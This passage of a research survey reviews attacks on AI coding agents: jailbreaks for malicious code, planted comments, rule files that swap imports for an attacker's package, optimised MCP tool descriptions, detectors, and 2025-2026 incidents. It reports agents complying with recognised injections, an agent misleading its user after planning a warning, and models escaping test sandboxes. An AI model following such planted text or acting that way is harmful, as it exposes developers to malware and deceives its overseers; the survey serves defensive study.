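| AmpleGCG | 32.6% | 26.3% | 41.1% | 61% |
| AdvPrompter | 14.6% | 39.0% | 46.4% | 54% |
| AutoDAN | 27.7% | 43.1% | 29.3% | 40% |
| RedCodeAgent | 7.5% | 20.0% | 72.5% | 78% |

One reason is that the agent refused few plain requests. If a jailbreak had removed every refusal without affecting the code, the success rate would have risen only from 55% to 65%. On RedCode-Gen, where the same agent refused 90% of plain requests, GCG raised the success rate from 9.4% to 35.6%. But the initial refusal rate doesn't fully explain the results, because the ReAct agent refused 34% of plain RedCode-Gen requests and GCG increased its refusals to 40%.

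Guo and colleagues' explanation is that these jailbreaks don't preserve the function of the code. The AdvPrompter results support this most clearly, because failures rose by nine percentage points while the refusal rate stayed the same. The researchers also found that 62.5% of requests succeeded with the plain wording, GCG or both. Together with the separate success rates, this implies that GCG made about 59 failed requests succeed and about 63 successful ones fail. The average success rates are nearly equal because these two large effects almost cancel out.

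Some jailbreaks also caused refusals. AutoDAN wraps a request in a story about a fictional character, and in one example OpenCodeInterpreter replied that it could help only with computer science. The story, which makes malware seem harmless to a chat model, can make a programming task look irrelevant to a specialised agent.

The attacks were also weak versions of the originals. GCG ran for 50 steps with 64 candidates each, so it tested 3,200 swaps, about one-eightieth of the number in the original experiments. It optimised against a related coding model rather than the target. Its goal was to make the reply begin with "Here is", but Zou and colleagues also had the reply repeat the request, to keep the model on the subject. AmpleGCG supplied one suffix per request, although it normally relies on trying many. With up to three rounds of optimisation and three queries, GCG reached 59.1% and AdvPrompter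 58.2%, both slightly better than a single plain request. The results therefore show that carelessly applied chat jailbreaks can backfire on code, but not that a stronger search would fail.

An attacker who tried the plain request and all four jailbreaks in turn, keeping whichever worked, would have succeeded on 68.6% of cases, close to RedCodeAgent's 72.5%. RedCodeAgent was faster, averaging 121 seconds per case compared with 150, and it found 82 successes on OpenCodeInterpreter that every separate method had missed. Its memory mattered more than the number of jailbreak tools it had. In a test with the cases in random order, its success rate fell from 70.3% to 61.2% without memory, but it still reached 65.7% with memory and only one jailbreak tool, GCG.

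Some of RedCodeAgent's success came from simple rewording. Several RedCode-Exec requests contain words that label them as dangerous, and RedCodeAgent replaced those words with neutral ones. A real attacker would probably not include such words, so the original requests may make agents look more cautious than they are.

### Malicious code in an empty folder, a file and a repository

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, tested how agents respond when an attacker supplies part of the malicious program. Their benchmark, JAWS-Bench, has three levels:

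- **JAWS-0** gives the agent an empty folder and one of the 182 written requests from RMCBench.
- **JAWS-1** gives it one of 100 malicious files with a section missing, and asks it to complete the file.
- **JAWS-M** gives it one of 180 malicious programs spread over several files, with the body of one function missing.

The researchers ran each task once, mainly with the open-source agent framework OpenHands, and applied four increasingly strict tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the agent had complied and whether the result was harmful. Programs checked the harmful code for syntax errors, and a separate agent tried to run it in a sandbox. Every rate is a share of all requests, so it cannot rise from one test to the next. The following averages cover the six models with results at all three levels.

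| Level | Complied | Harmful result | Valid syntax | Ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAWS-0, empty folder | 56% | 54% | 50% | 28% |
| JAWS-1, one file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| JAWS-M, several files | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

Existing code raised compliance most in models that were more cautious about written requests. GPT-4.1 complied with 33% of requests when the folder was empty, 98% when it contained one file and 97% when it contained several. Saha and colleagues suggest that a gap in existing code makes the request look like ordinary code completion.

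In JAWS-1, the agents' code rarely ran, mostly because the agents lacked skill. In about half the runs, at least one attempt to replace the missing section with the editing tool changed nothing, and in about 11% the agent never managed the edit. Agents also left out necessary imports and entry points. In JAWS-M, the surrounding files showed how the parts fitted together, and the average rate of running code rose from 4% to 31%.

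The strictest test, "ran without errors", requires only that the program finished and reported no error, so spyware that found nothing to steal and stopped would pass. In JAWS-1 and JAWS-M, the judge was instructed to count any completed section as harmful because it formed part of a malicious program. The high rates of harmful results at these levels therefore mostly measure compliance.

The agent also gives an attacker more help in JAWS-0, where it writes a whole program from a description, than in JAWS-M, where the attacker already has nearly all of the program. An open model without safety training wrote every JAWS-M program, including the function that the researchers removed, so an attacker with that model would not need the agent's help. The JAWS-M result is more worrying when attackers have malware that they can't finish or repair themselves.

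### Removing the malicious words

JAWS-0 includes explicit requests, which name the attack, and implicit ones, which describe what the program should do. An implicit request might describe a program that sends heavy traffic to a server without calling it a flood attack. Saha and colleagues report that harmful results were up to 3.45 times as common with implicit requests as with explicit ones.

That highest figure is for OpenAI's o1 and is probably a mistake. The comparison gives o1 a success rate of 18.75% with explicit requests and 64.71% with implicit ones, but the full results give 26.47% for implicit requests. The 26.47% figure fits o1's overall rate of 22.61%, which is the average of 18.75% and 26.47%. If 26.47% is correct, o1's success rate with implicit requests is about 1.4 times its rate with explicit ones.

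| Model | Explicit request | Implicit request | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 49.0% | 3.3 times |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.3% | 71.6% | 2.7 times |
| Mistral Large | 57.5% | 91.1% | 1.6 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.8% | 92.2% | 1.4 times |
| o1, full results | 18.8% | 26.5% | 1.4 times |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60.0% | 80.4% | 1.3 times |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.5% | 84.0% | 1.2 times |

The increase appears for every model, so the correction doesn't affect the main finding. Models plausibly rely on words such as "attack" to recognise a malicious request. However, judging by the percentages, most models received 80 explicit and 102 implicit requests, so the two groups cannot match one to one, and differences in the tasks may explain some of the gap. An implicit request can also have an innocent purpose. Engineers send heavy traffic to their own servers to test their capacity, and a model that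 refused every such request would be less useful to them.

### How the agent framework affects refusals

A model can produce harmful results more often as an agent than as a chatbot. When Saha and colleagues gave the seven models explicit JAWS-0 requests, the models produced harmful results 31% of the time on average when queried directly and 45% when run inside OpenHands. The rate for Llama-3-8B rose from 35.0% to 72.5%.

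A possible reason, based on the logs, is that OpenHands ran without a person, so when a model refused, the framework automatically told it to continue and not to ask for human help. This message is meant to stop agents from giving up on difficult bugs, but it can also lead a model to abandon a refusal. In one example, GPT-4.1 received the message and planned a harmless educational demonstration, which it turned into attack code in later steps.

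For GPT-4.1, by contrast, the overall rate of harmful results fell from 34.1% to 15.0% inside the framework. The model often responded with clarifying questions and, with nobody there to answer, wrote no code. The effect of a framework therefore depends on how it handles refusals and questions. In a comparison of frameworks using GPT-4.1, the overall rate was similar in OpenHands (32%) and SWE-Agent (31%), but explicit requests succeeded 15% of the time in OpenHands and 29% in SWE-Agent.

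Saha and colleagues also tried a simple defence on JAWS-M by adding a system prompt instruction that told the agent to inspect the request and the files for possible harm before starting. Compliance fell by 19 to 43 percentage points for four models and hardly changed for Qwen3-235B. This is a large improvement for one paragraph of text, but the test used a fixed set of attacks and measured only compliance with malicious tasks. A useful defence would also have to let honest developers work on security tools.

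### Attacks over several turns

A user who talks to an assistant for several turns can react to its answers and build up context before asking for anything harmful. In *RedCoder*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker model, also called RedCoder, to do this. They first had one model attack a coding model behind a safety filter, while an Amazon vulnerability scanner checked the code. Another model compared failed conversations with later successes and recorded what had changed. They then trained RedCoder on the successful conversations and let it look up the recorded strategies during new ones.

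The goal was insecure code, such as a function that passes a user's text straight to the operating system, rather than malware. The figures below show how often the scanner found a vulnerability in tests with 170 tasks.

| Attack | CodeLlama-7B | CodeGemma-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 9.4% | 23.5% | 14.7% | 9.4% |
| GCG | 2.4% | 1.8% | 33.1% | 22.5% |
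| AutoDAN | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| RedCoder | 39.4% | 61.2% | 65.3% | 40.0% |

GCG did worse than the plain request on two models and AutoDAN did worse on all four, which is consistent with RedCodeAgent's results. Both attacks are designed to make the model agree to a request, but an attempt succeeds only if the scanner finds a particular flaw in the code. RedCoder's advantage is large, but part of it may arise because Mo and colleagues counted a conversation as a success if any reply contained a vulnerability, which gave the model more chances to make a mistake in longer conversations.

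Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, obtained a higher success rate without an optimiser. The researchers, both at the Alan Turing Institute in London, tested GitHub Copilot between April and June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They tested each model on 204 harmful requests from three benchmarks, for a total of 816 combinations of request and model.

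When the researchers sent the 816 requests directly, 8 succeeded. Eight also succeeded when Copilot read the requests from a file, and eight when a single message asked it to add the harmful material to some code. When the researchers spread the request over an ordinary development task, all 816 succeeded. The harmful answers first appeared after about six exchanges. The researchers supplied the benchmark requests but none of the answers, and followed the same script for every model.

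Two experts judged every answer from the longer task to be specific, usable and responsive to the request. This is a stricter standard than the absence of a refusal, but nobody ran the code. Most of the answers weren't malicious programs, because 126 of the 204 requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, which cover harm in general. The other 78 came from Hammurabi's Code, a set of harmful programming requests that included all the direct requests that succeeded. The experts' perfect agreement is also less informative than it seems, because they apparently received only answers from the longer task, with no known failures included to test their judgement.

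The 816 successes are probably not independent either, because Kumar and Maple usually added requests in small batches within a continuing session. A model had often already written several harmful answers when it received the next request. If the successes were independent, the attack's true failure rate would almost certainly be below 0.4%, but the evidence is closer to a few long sessions per model, all of which succeeded, than to 816 separate attacks. The results still show a serious failure in a widely used product, with models much newer than those in the RedCodeAgent and JAWS-Bench experiments.

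Kumar and Maple conclude that the development workflow caused the failure. Their comparisons show that neither reading a request from a file nor a single request to edit code was enough to cause it. But none of the three comparisons used several turns, so they don't separate the effect of a coding task from the effect of a longer conversation. A conversation of the same length without programming would have helped to distinguish the two. The study covers only one product and models from two companies. The researchers also withheld their exact prompts to prevent misuse, which makes the result harder to reproduce. They told the affected companies about their findings, according to Help Net Security's *Your coding agent says no in chat and yes in the code*.

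In the longer task, Copilot wrote the harmful material into files, so a filter that checks only its chat replies could miss it. Kumar and Maple recommend checking the files an agent produces and monitoring the whole session instead of each message separately.

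## Experiments in which a third party plants text that a coding assistant reads

An outsider who wants to attack a developer through their coding assistant has to get text into the model's input. Coding assistants read from at least five places that outsiders can write to.

| Place | How an outsider's text gets there | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule file | The developer downloads a shared file or accepts a change to the project's own | At the start of a session |
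| Repository text | A contributor adds it, or someone copies it in with other code | When the agent opens the file |
| Tool description | The developer connects the agent to the outsider's tool | Often with every request, even if the agent never uses the tool |
| Tool result | The agent calls the outsider's tool or opens their web page | After the call |
| Code near the cursor | The developer works in copied code, or other software alters the editor's requests | At each completion |

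The attacker usually has to write the planted text before knowing what the developer will ask for, so they need a universal prompt optimised on a surrogate model.

### Comments that make code completions insecure

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on code completion tools, the simplest kind of coding assistant. The attack, INSEC, inserts a short comment on the line above where the tool will write code. The comment makes the tool more likely to suggest code with a particular security flaw, such as a database query open to SQL injection. INSEC adds the same comment to every request, so the comment also has to leave ordinary suggestions intact.

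Let $p$ be the code before the cursor, $s$ the code after it, and $c$ the completion that the tool $G$ suggests. INSEC looks for the comment $\sigma$ with the highest vulnerability rate:

$$V(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{(p,s)}\big[\Pr(p + c + s \text{ is vulnerable})\big], \qquad c \sim G(p + \sigma,\; s)$$

The attack is black-box, so it estimates this rate by asking for completions:

1. It starts with a pool of comments. Some are random tokens, and others follow simple ideas, such as a note that the program has already made its input safe.
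2. It replaces a random number of tokens in each comment with random ones.
3. It requests 16 completions for each of four training tasks, and simple rules count the vulnerable ones.
4. It keeps the best 20 comments, old or new, and returns to the second step.
5. At the end, it chooses the comment that does best on four other tasks.

The researchers tested 16 kinds of flaw in five programming languages. They used CodeQL, a program that analyses code without running it, to check whether each completion was vulnerable. In a manual check of 50 cases, 98% of the vulnerabilities CodeQL reported were real. INSEC raised the vulnerability rate by around 50 percentage points on most of the tools. To test whether the completions still worked, the researchers removed single lines from programming exercises and ran the exercises' own tests on the results. The share that passed fell by less than 22% in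 relative terms on every tool, and hardly at all on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and GitHub Copilot. Finding a comment for one flaw on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct cost at most $5.80.

On the small open model StarCoder-3B, the starting comments alone brought the vulnerability rate to 50%, and the search raised it considerably further. Five tokens were enough for most targets. Comments optimised on two open models also worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, raising its rate of vulnerable code from 22% without an attack to 55% or 59%, depending on the open model. Comments optimised on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct itself raised the rate to 73%.

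These results show that a few tokens can bias a completion tool, but they don't show that a comment in a repository would do so. In the researchers' demonstration, a malicious editor plug-in altered the Copilot extension so that it added the optimised comment to each request without the developer seeing it. A comment in a file would only occasionally be directly above the cursor, and most of the optimised comments were an odd mixture of words, code and foreign characters that a developer might notice. A malicious plug-in can already run commands on the developer's machine, so INSEC would mainly help an attacker who wants the flaw to end up in the software that the developer ships. The researchers ran the tests in 2024, using the standard Copilot plug-in from June of that year.

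### A rule file that changes an import

Good rule files take effort to write, so many developers download them from public collections. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies rule files with a planted passage that tells the agent to replace a well-known package with the attacker's. The agent might import `numpy_hl` instead of `numpy`. The attacker publishes the replacement on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software, and includes hidden code that runs when the developer's program uses the package.

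The term "package hallucination" comes from models' tendency to name packages that don't exist. In this attack, the attacker chooses the package and the agent follows an instruction. The attacker is assumed to know nothing about the victim's model, agent framework or task.

The passage is hard to optimise partly because the agent's input is long. In one example that Wang and colleagues break down, the passage takes up 139 of 13,826 tokens, or 1%. The feedback is also poor, because a full run of an agent is slow and shows only whether the final code imports the package.

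#### The search and its score

The researchers' attack, PackHallu, starts from one plain sentence that asks for the replacement. An attacker model then improves it over 20 rounds:

1. The attacker model criticises each current passage, explaining why an agent might ignore it.
2. It proposes a strategy to fix the weakness and writes three new versions.
3. A surrogate agent attempts ten programming tasks with each new version in its rule file.
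4. The five versions with the highest scores go on to the next round.

After the last round, PackHallu returns the best passage found in any round. The first round produces three versions, the second produces nine, and each of the remaining eighteen produces fifteen, for a total of 282 versions and 2,820 attempted tasks. The search took 24 to 30 hours on one or two graphics processors.

To save time, the surrogate is a language model that simulates an agent's whole session in one reply, including its reasoning and tool calls. The same model also serves as the attacker model, so it is in effect working out why it would ignore the passage itself. PackHallu counts how often the attacker's package appears anywhere in this simulated session, which the researchers call the trajectory. For a passage $p$ tested on $T$ tasks, the score is

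$$\text{score}(p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{q=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\, n_q(p) \geq \tau \,\big]$$

where $n_q(p)$ is the number of mentions in task $q$, $\tau$ is a threshold, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

If the agent plans to use the attacker's package but then imports the real one, a check of the final code would score this as a complete failure, while the trajectory score can count it as progress. But the trajectory score could also give a point when an agent names the package only to reject it. The score is therefore a rough guide for the search, and the researchers used stricter measures to test the finished passage.

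#### Two measures of success

The import rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's code imports the attacker's package, counting only tasks on which the agent imports the real package when there is no attack. The trigger rate is the share on which the code also runs and sets off the package's hidden behaviour, which in these tests just printed a message. It leaves out tasks on which the agent's code fails even without an attack, so it can occasionally be higher than the import rate.

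Wang and colleagues hosted their packages on a private copy of PyPI and did not install them in advance. The main tests used the agent framework OpenHands with five open models of 7 to 31 billion parameters. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, required the agent to write a program from scratch, and involved five real packages: pandas, numpy, matplotlib, scipy and seaborn. PackHallu's import rate averaged 79% and its trigger rate 68%. The researchers optimised the passage only for numpy and changed the package names for the other four.

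### Which kind of optimisation matters

The researchers compared PackHallu with five other attacks. The averages below give equal weight to each combination of model and package.

| Attack | How it produces the text | Import rate | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObliInjection | Gradient search, with the victim's weights | 6% | 4% |
| GCG | Gradient search, with the victim's weights | 7% | 5% |
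| Repeat | One plain sentence, written three times | 14% | 10% |
| Combined | A hand-written template of known tricks | 15% | 11% |
| TAP | An attacker model revises readable text | 45% | 34% |
| PackHallu | An attacker model revises readable text | 79% | 68% |

Optimisation clearly helps, since PackHallu starts from the sentence used in the Repeat attack and outperforms it. But the two gradient searches did worse than handwritten text, even though they could use the victim model's weights. PackHallu's import rate is about 1.8 times TAP's. The paper's text reports that it is more than five times the runner-up's, but it treats the Combined attack as the runner-up, and TAP did much better than Combined.

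GCG may have done badly partly because of how the researchers used it. They ran it for 200 steps, compared with 500 in Zou and colleagues' experiments, and optimised for a reply that opens with code importing the package. Agents often begin with a plan or a tool call instead, so that target may have been unlikely. These results don't rule out a stronger gradient attack, but they suggest that attackers gain little from access to a model's weights if an attacker model can write a persuasive instruction without it.

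PackHallu's settings help explain its lead over TAP. In one set-up, it had an import rate of 84%. Scoring only the final code reduced this to 57%, and removing the attacker model's critique reduced it to 62%. Testing each version on one task instead of ten reduced it the most, to 22%. With one task, every score is either 0 or 1, so the search can't distinguish a passage that works occasionally from one that works nearly every time. The starting sentence mattered little. In another test, the default and four paraphrases all led to import rates between 95% and 100%.

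#### The attention explanation

Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the model's attention went to the planted text, averaged over all its layers and attention heads. They report results for one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on the seaborn tasks.

| Attack | Share of attention | Import rate |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 0.24% | 32.5% |
| Repeat | 0.26% | 17.5% |
| GCG | 0.32% | 22.5% |
| TAP | 0.32% | 55.0% |
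| ObliInjection | 0.33% | 0.0% |
| PackHallu | 0.68% | 97.5% |

They argue that planted text has to attract the model's attention and also contain an instruction the model can follow. GCG and ObliInjection attracted as much attention as TAP, but their optimised tokens did not form an instruction. PackHallu's text was a clear instruction and attracted twice as much attention.

The comparison between TAP and ObliInjection supports the view that attention alone isn't enough for an attack to succeed. The evidence that more attention causes more success is weaker, because six attacks on one model and one package can show only a correlation. The researchers did not change the attention to see whether the import rate changed with it, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues did run this kind of test on jailbreak suffixes. Even PackHallu's passage received less than 1% of the attention, although such a passage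 makes up 1% of the input in the researchers' example.

### Transfer to other agents and tasks

In the main tests, the attacker optimised the passage on the same model and framework the victim used, which a real attacker might not be able to do. Wang and colleagues therefore took the passage they had optimised with OpenHands and Qwen3-Coder-30B and tried it on other agents.

When only the model changed, the average import rate over the five packages was 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 76% for GPT-5.5, 73% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 35% for the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. When only the framework changed, the individual results for five other frameworks averaged about 76%, though the paper's text gives 72%. The original agent's baseline import rate for numpy is uncertain, because the paper lists it as 82% in two places and 25% in another.

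These attacks transferred far better than GCG text did in the prompt injection tests on GPT-5. The two kinds of attack had different goals, so the results aren't directly comparable, but readable instructions have an advantage because any model that understands English can follow them. Wang and colleagues found that models that were better at the programming tasks were generally easier to attack, and suggest this is because those models follow rule files more faithfully.

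The import rate varied widely with the type of task. It was 53% on DS-1000, a set of data science problems, and 19% (8 of 43 tasks) on RefactorBench, where the agent edits several files in an existing project. The trigger rate on RefactorBench was 16%. The researchers think the surrounding code dilutes the planted passage. RefactorBench resembles much of the work that developers give to agents, so the 79% from the main tests is probably too high for established projects.

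For most of the attacks, packages with more downloads were harder to replace, although this pattern is based on only five packages.

#### Claude Code and Cursor

The researchers also tried the passage on two commercial agents, changing both the framework and the model.

| Agent and model | Average import rate | Average trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 43% |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 84% | 83% |
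| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 88% | 87% |

Every agent ran in its autonomous mode, with manual confirmations switched off. A developer approving each command might notice an unfamiliar package before the agent installed it, so the results are most relevant to people who let agents work unattended.

Claude Code's full records for the 87 numpy tasks show why it resisted better. The attack succeeded on 27 tasks. In 22 of these, the agent cited the planted rule as a legitimate requirement, and in two it complied without comment. In the other three, it recognised the passage as an attack and complied anyway. In one of those three, it wrote in its reasoning that it would warn the user, but in its final message it told the user to install the attacker's package.

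Of the 60 failures, the agent refused in 16 because it was suspicious of the rule, and simply used numpy in 11. In the other 33, it first tried to import the attacker's package and went back to numpy only after the import failed because the package wasn't installed. Together with the 27 successes, this means the agent followed the planted rule at some point in 60 of the 87 tasks, or 69%. If the package had already been installed, the attack's success rate could have been much higher than 31%.

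### Tool descriptions that work whatever the user asks

Many coding agents can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Each tool comes with a description, for the model, of what it does and when to use it. If the agent framework puts every description into the model's input, a hostile description can influence the agent even when the developer's request is unrelated to the tool.

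In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) optimised descriptions of this kind to make the agent run a chosen command on the developer's machine in response to any request. The attack, also called QueryIPI, relies on knowing the agent's internal prompt, meaning its system prompt and the descriptions of its built-in tools. Copies of many products' internal prompts are available online.

In each of up to 20 rounds, an attacker model writes two new descriptions that imitate the style of the agent's own tools. A simulated agent answers a set of training requests with each description in place, and a judge gives every answer a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the agent ran the command. The description with the highest total continues to the next round. If the agent ignored the description, the attacker model makes it more prominent. If the agent refused, the attacker model looks for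 the safety rule in the internal prompt that caused the refusal. The attacker model sees some of the agent's answers but not the requests behind them, which keeps it from tailoring the description to particular requests.

The researchers built simulated versions of Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, Copilot and Trae from leaked prompts and ran them on Claude Sonnet 4. They tested ten commands, each with ten requests taken from a large collection of general chatbot conversations.

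| Attack on the five simulated agents | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Hand-written description | 50% |
| QueryIPI, 2 training requests, no internal prompt | 20% |
| QueryIPI, 2 training requests, a related public prompt | 71% |
| QueryIPI, 2 training requests, the exact prompt | 70% |
| QueryIPI, 4 training requests, the exact prompt | 82% |
| QueryIPI, 8 training requests, the exact prompt | 87% |

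Knowing the internal prompt mattered more than having extra training requests. Without the prompt, the search did worse than a person writing by hand. A related version of the prompt was as useful as the exact one, so a company can't rely on small changes to its prompt to stop the attack. Results improved when the number of training requests rose from two to eight, which fits PackHallu's result that a universal text needs testing on many tasks.

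On the real products, the descriptions optimised in simulation succeeded 50% of the time on average, compared with 2% for the hand-written ones. The drop from 87% may reflect defences that the simulations lacked. Changing the model had a larger effect. Running the simulated agents on GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cut QueryIPI's average success rate to 26%, and its rate on the simulated Copilot from 85% to almost nothing. PackHallu's text transferred much better between models, possibly because choosing a package is a normal subject for a project rule, whereas an unrelated tool that requires a command on every request is more suspicious.

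### Old and new versions of six coding tools

Many of the same researchers also ran a broader test of real products. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) attacked Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae, and later repeated the tests on 2026 versions of most of them. They adapted a hand-written template to each product, so the results show how exposed the tools were to attacks that did not use an optimised prompt.

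In the first stage of the attack, the researchers used an outside tool to extract each agent's internal prompt and learn how the agent works. They compared this with PLeak, which optimises a text on a local surrogate and transfers it to the target. PLeak's text, optimised on Llama-2, failed on every simulated agent. The second stage splits the attack's instructions between the tool's description, which is written to persuade the agent to call the tool, and the tool's result, which contains an instruction to download and run a script.

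The user always asked for a maze game, and the researchers tried the attack up to ten times on each combination of product and model. It worked at least once on all 25 combinations of older products and models, with an average success rate of 73%. When they put all the instructions into the description, the average was 10%. The researchers think models are more likely to treat a description as information and a result as guidance on what to do next. A result also usually comes near the end of the input.

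The success rates below are for the two-part attack.

| Product | Old version, Sonnet 4.5 | New version, Sonnet 4.5 | New version, Sonnet 4.6 | New version, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Windsurf | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Cursor | 100% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Code | 70% | 0% | 0% | Not offered |
| Trae | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 100% |
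| Copilot | 20% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers couldn't test a new version of Copilot because GitHub had suspended new individual subscriptions. They attribute most of the improvement in Cursor and Claude Code to a change in how these products handle outside tools. The new versions at first show the model only the tools' names, so the hostile description never reaches it. The attack's success rate with Sonnet 4.5 fell sharply even though the model stayed the same, which supports this explanation.

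Xie and colleagues call this separation the decisive defence and say that better model training alone is not enough. Their results only partly support this. Cline and Windsurf still gave the model full descriptions, yet the attack's success rate on both fell from 100% to 0% when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7 also resisted every attempt. On these products, the choice of model decided whether the attack worked. Changing the framework has the advantage of helping weaker models too, as Cursor's 30% attack success rate with Gemini 3.1 Pro shows.

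Each zero comes from at most ten attempts. An attack that works 26% of the time would still fail all ten about 5% of the time. The maze game request also gave the agent no good reason to call the outside tool. The experiment did not test what happens when a developer uses that tool for its advertised purpose, in which case the tool's result would still reach the model.

As a separate safeguard, the older version of Claude Code used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to check commands before running them. The smaller model saw only the command and correctly reported it as unsafe. But the main model, which had read the hostile description and result, treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command. A check like this is much stronger if the framework enforces the verdict instead of passing it to the model under attack.

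An attacker also has to persuade someone to connect the tool. This may not be very hard, because public MCP registries do little to vet submissions. Xie and colleagues cite a survey of 67,057 listed servers in which Li and Gao found 212 that an outsider could take over through the maintainer's account and 304 that an outsider could take over through a redirected link.

### Detectors for rule files and tool descriptions

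Developers might catch the planted passage by scanning a rule file before using it. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 100 harmless rule files from public collections and on copies of those files with a PackHallu passage added at the top.

| Detector | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's classifier | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
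| PromptArmor, using GPT-5 | 20% | 34% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |

Rule files are difficult for these detectors because harmless ones also consist of instructions to the agent. PromptArmor, which asks a language model whether a text contains an injection, flagged a third of them.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than the table suggests, because most rule files are presumably harmless. If 100 of 10,000 files were malicious, PIShield would catch 79 and also flag 1,089 harmless files, so only about one warning in 15 would be correct. Developers might soon ignore the warnings. The researchers also did not adapt PackHallu to the detectors, so the reported miss rates may be too low.

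Hostile tool descriptions were easier to detect when they were written by hand. In the tests of six coding tools, a version of PromptGuard flagged all six descriptions and five of the six tool results. Two scanners designed for MCP tools, Agent-Scan and MCP Safety Scanner, caught the attack on every product. Xie and colleagues had not tried to hide their text, so these results only cover undisguised attacks.

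Perplexity filters missed both the hand-written and the optimised descriptions. *QueryIPI* reports that ordinary tool descriptions had an average perplexity of 1,423, while its hostile ones averaged 59. A language model had written the hostile descriptions in fluent English, whereas real descriptions are often terse and full of technical names. A filter that rejects improbable text would therefore block many legitimate tools before it blocked the attack.

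## Incidents, developers' measurements and safeguards in deployed coding tools

Attackers have already misused deployed coding tools, but published accounts of the best-known incidents describe prompts in ordinary English and report no optimised ones. Developers do routinely use automatic searches to test and train their models.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Anthropic found a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, and it targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

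The attackers were Claude's users, so this was a jailbreak. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also broke each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of Claude without the wider plan. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The implicit requests in JAWS-Bench work in a similar way.

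Anthropic estimates, from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Outsiders can't check this estimate without the logs. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also decided when to use stolen credentials and which data to take. The operators had to check Claude's results because it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery.

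Claude's safety training did not stop the campaign. Anthropic detected it because it lasted so long, which supports Kumar and Maple's advice to monitor whole sessions instead of separate messages.

In two other incidents in 2025, attackers targeted the developers who used the tools. In August, attackers stole the credentials for publishing Nx, a popular set of build tools for JavaScript, and released versions that contained malware. When a developer installed one, the malware searched the machine for AI command-line tools, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It ran them with their permission prompts switched off and prompted them to find files that might hold keys, passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. It then uploaded what it had collected to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

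A month earlier, an attacker had used an access token with excessive permissions to add a prompt to the source code of the Amazon Q extension for the editor VS Code. The prompt instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version without noticing. It later reported in a security bulletin that the attacker's code had failed to run because of an error in it, and that no customers lost anything.

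In both cases, hostile software launched the agent and supplied the user's message, so neither was an ordinary prompt injection. Training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted data doesn't help here, because the framework labels the message as the user's. The model would have to refuse because of what the message asks for, but developers also sometimes ask an agent to search for files or delete them.

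The two best-documented cases of 2026 took place in tests, not in deployed tools. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape from an isolated test environment and had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own security evaluations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. These cases are relevant to how far anyone can rely on a sandbox, but they do not show how often attackers use optimised prompts, because the developers had set the security tasks themselves and no outsider had to jailbreak the models.

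### What the absence of optimised prompts shows

The 2025 incidents are good evidence that attackers did not need an optimised prompt. The espionage group only had to lie about its job. The Nx attackers could already run code on the victim's machine and used the agent only to search it. Better resistance to adversarial suffixes would not have prevented either attack.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that attackers don't use such prompts at all. Anthropic described the espionage group's prompts as carefully crafted but did not publish them. Searches like PAIR and TAP also produce role-play in ordinary English, so an investigator reading a logged prompt may be unable to tell whether a person or an algorithm wrote it. A long run of failed variations would suggest an automated search, but an attacker who runs the search on a surrogate model leaves no such record with the provider.

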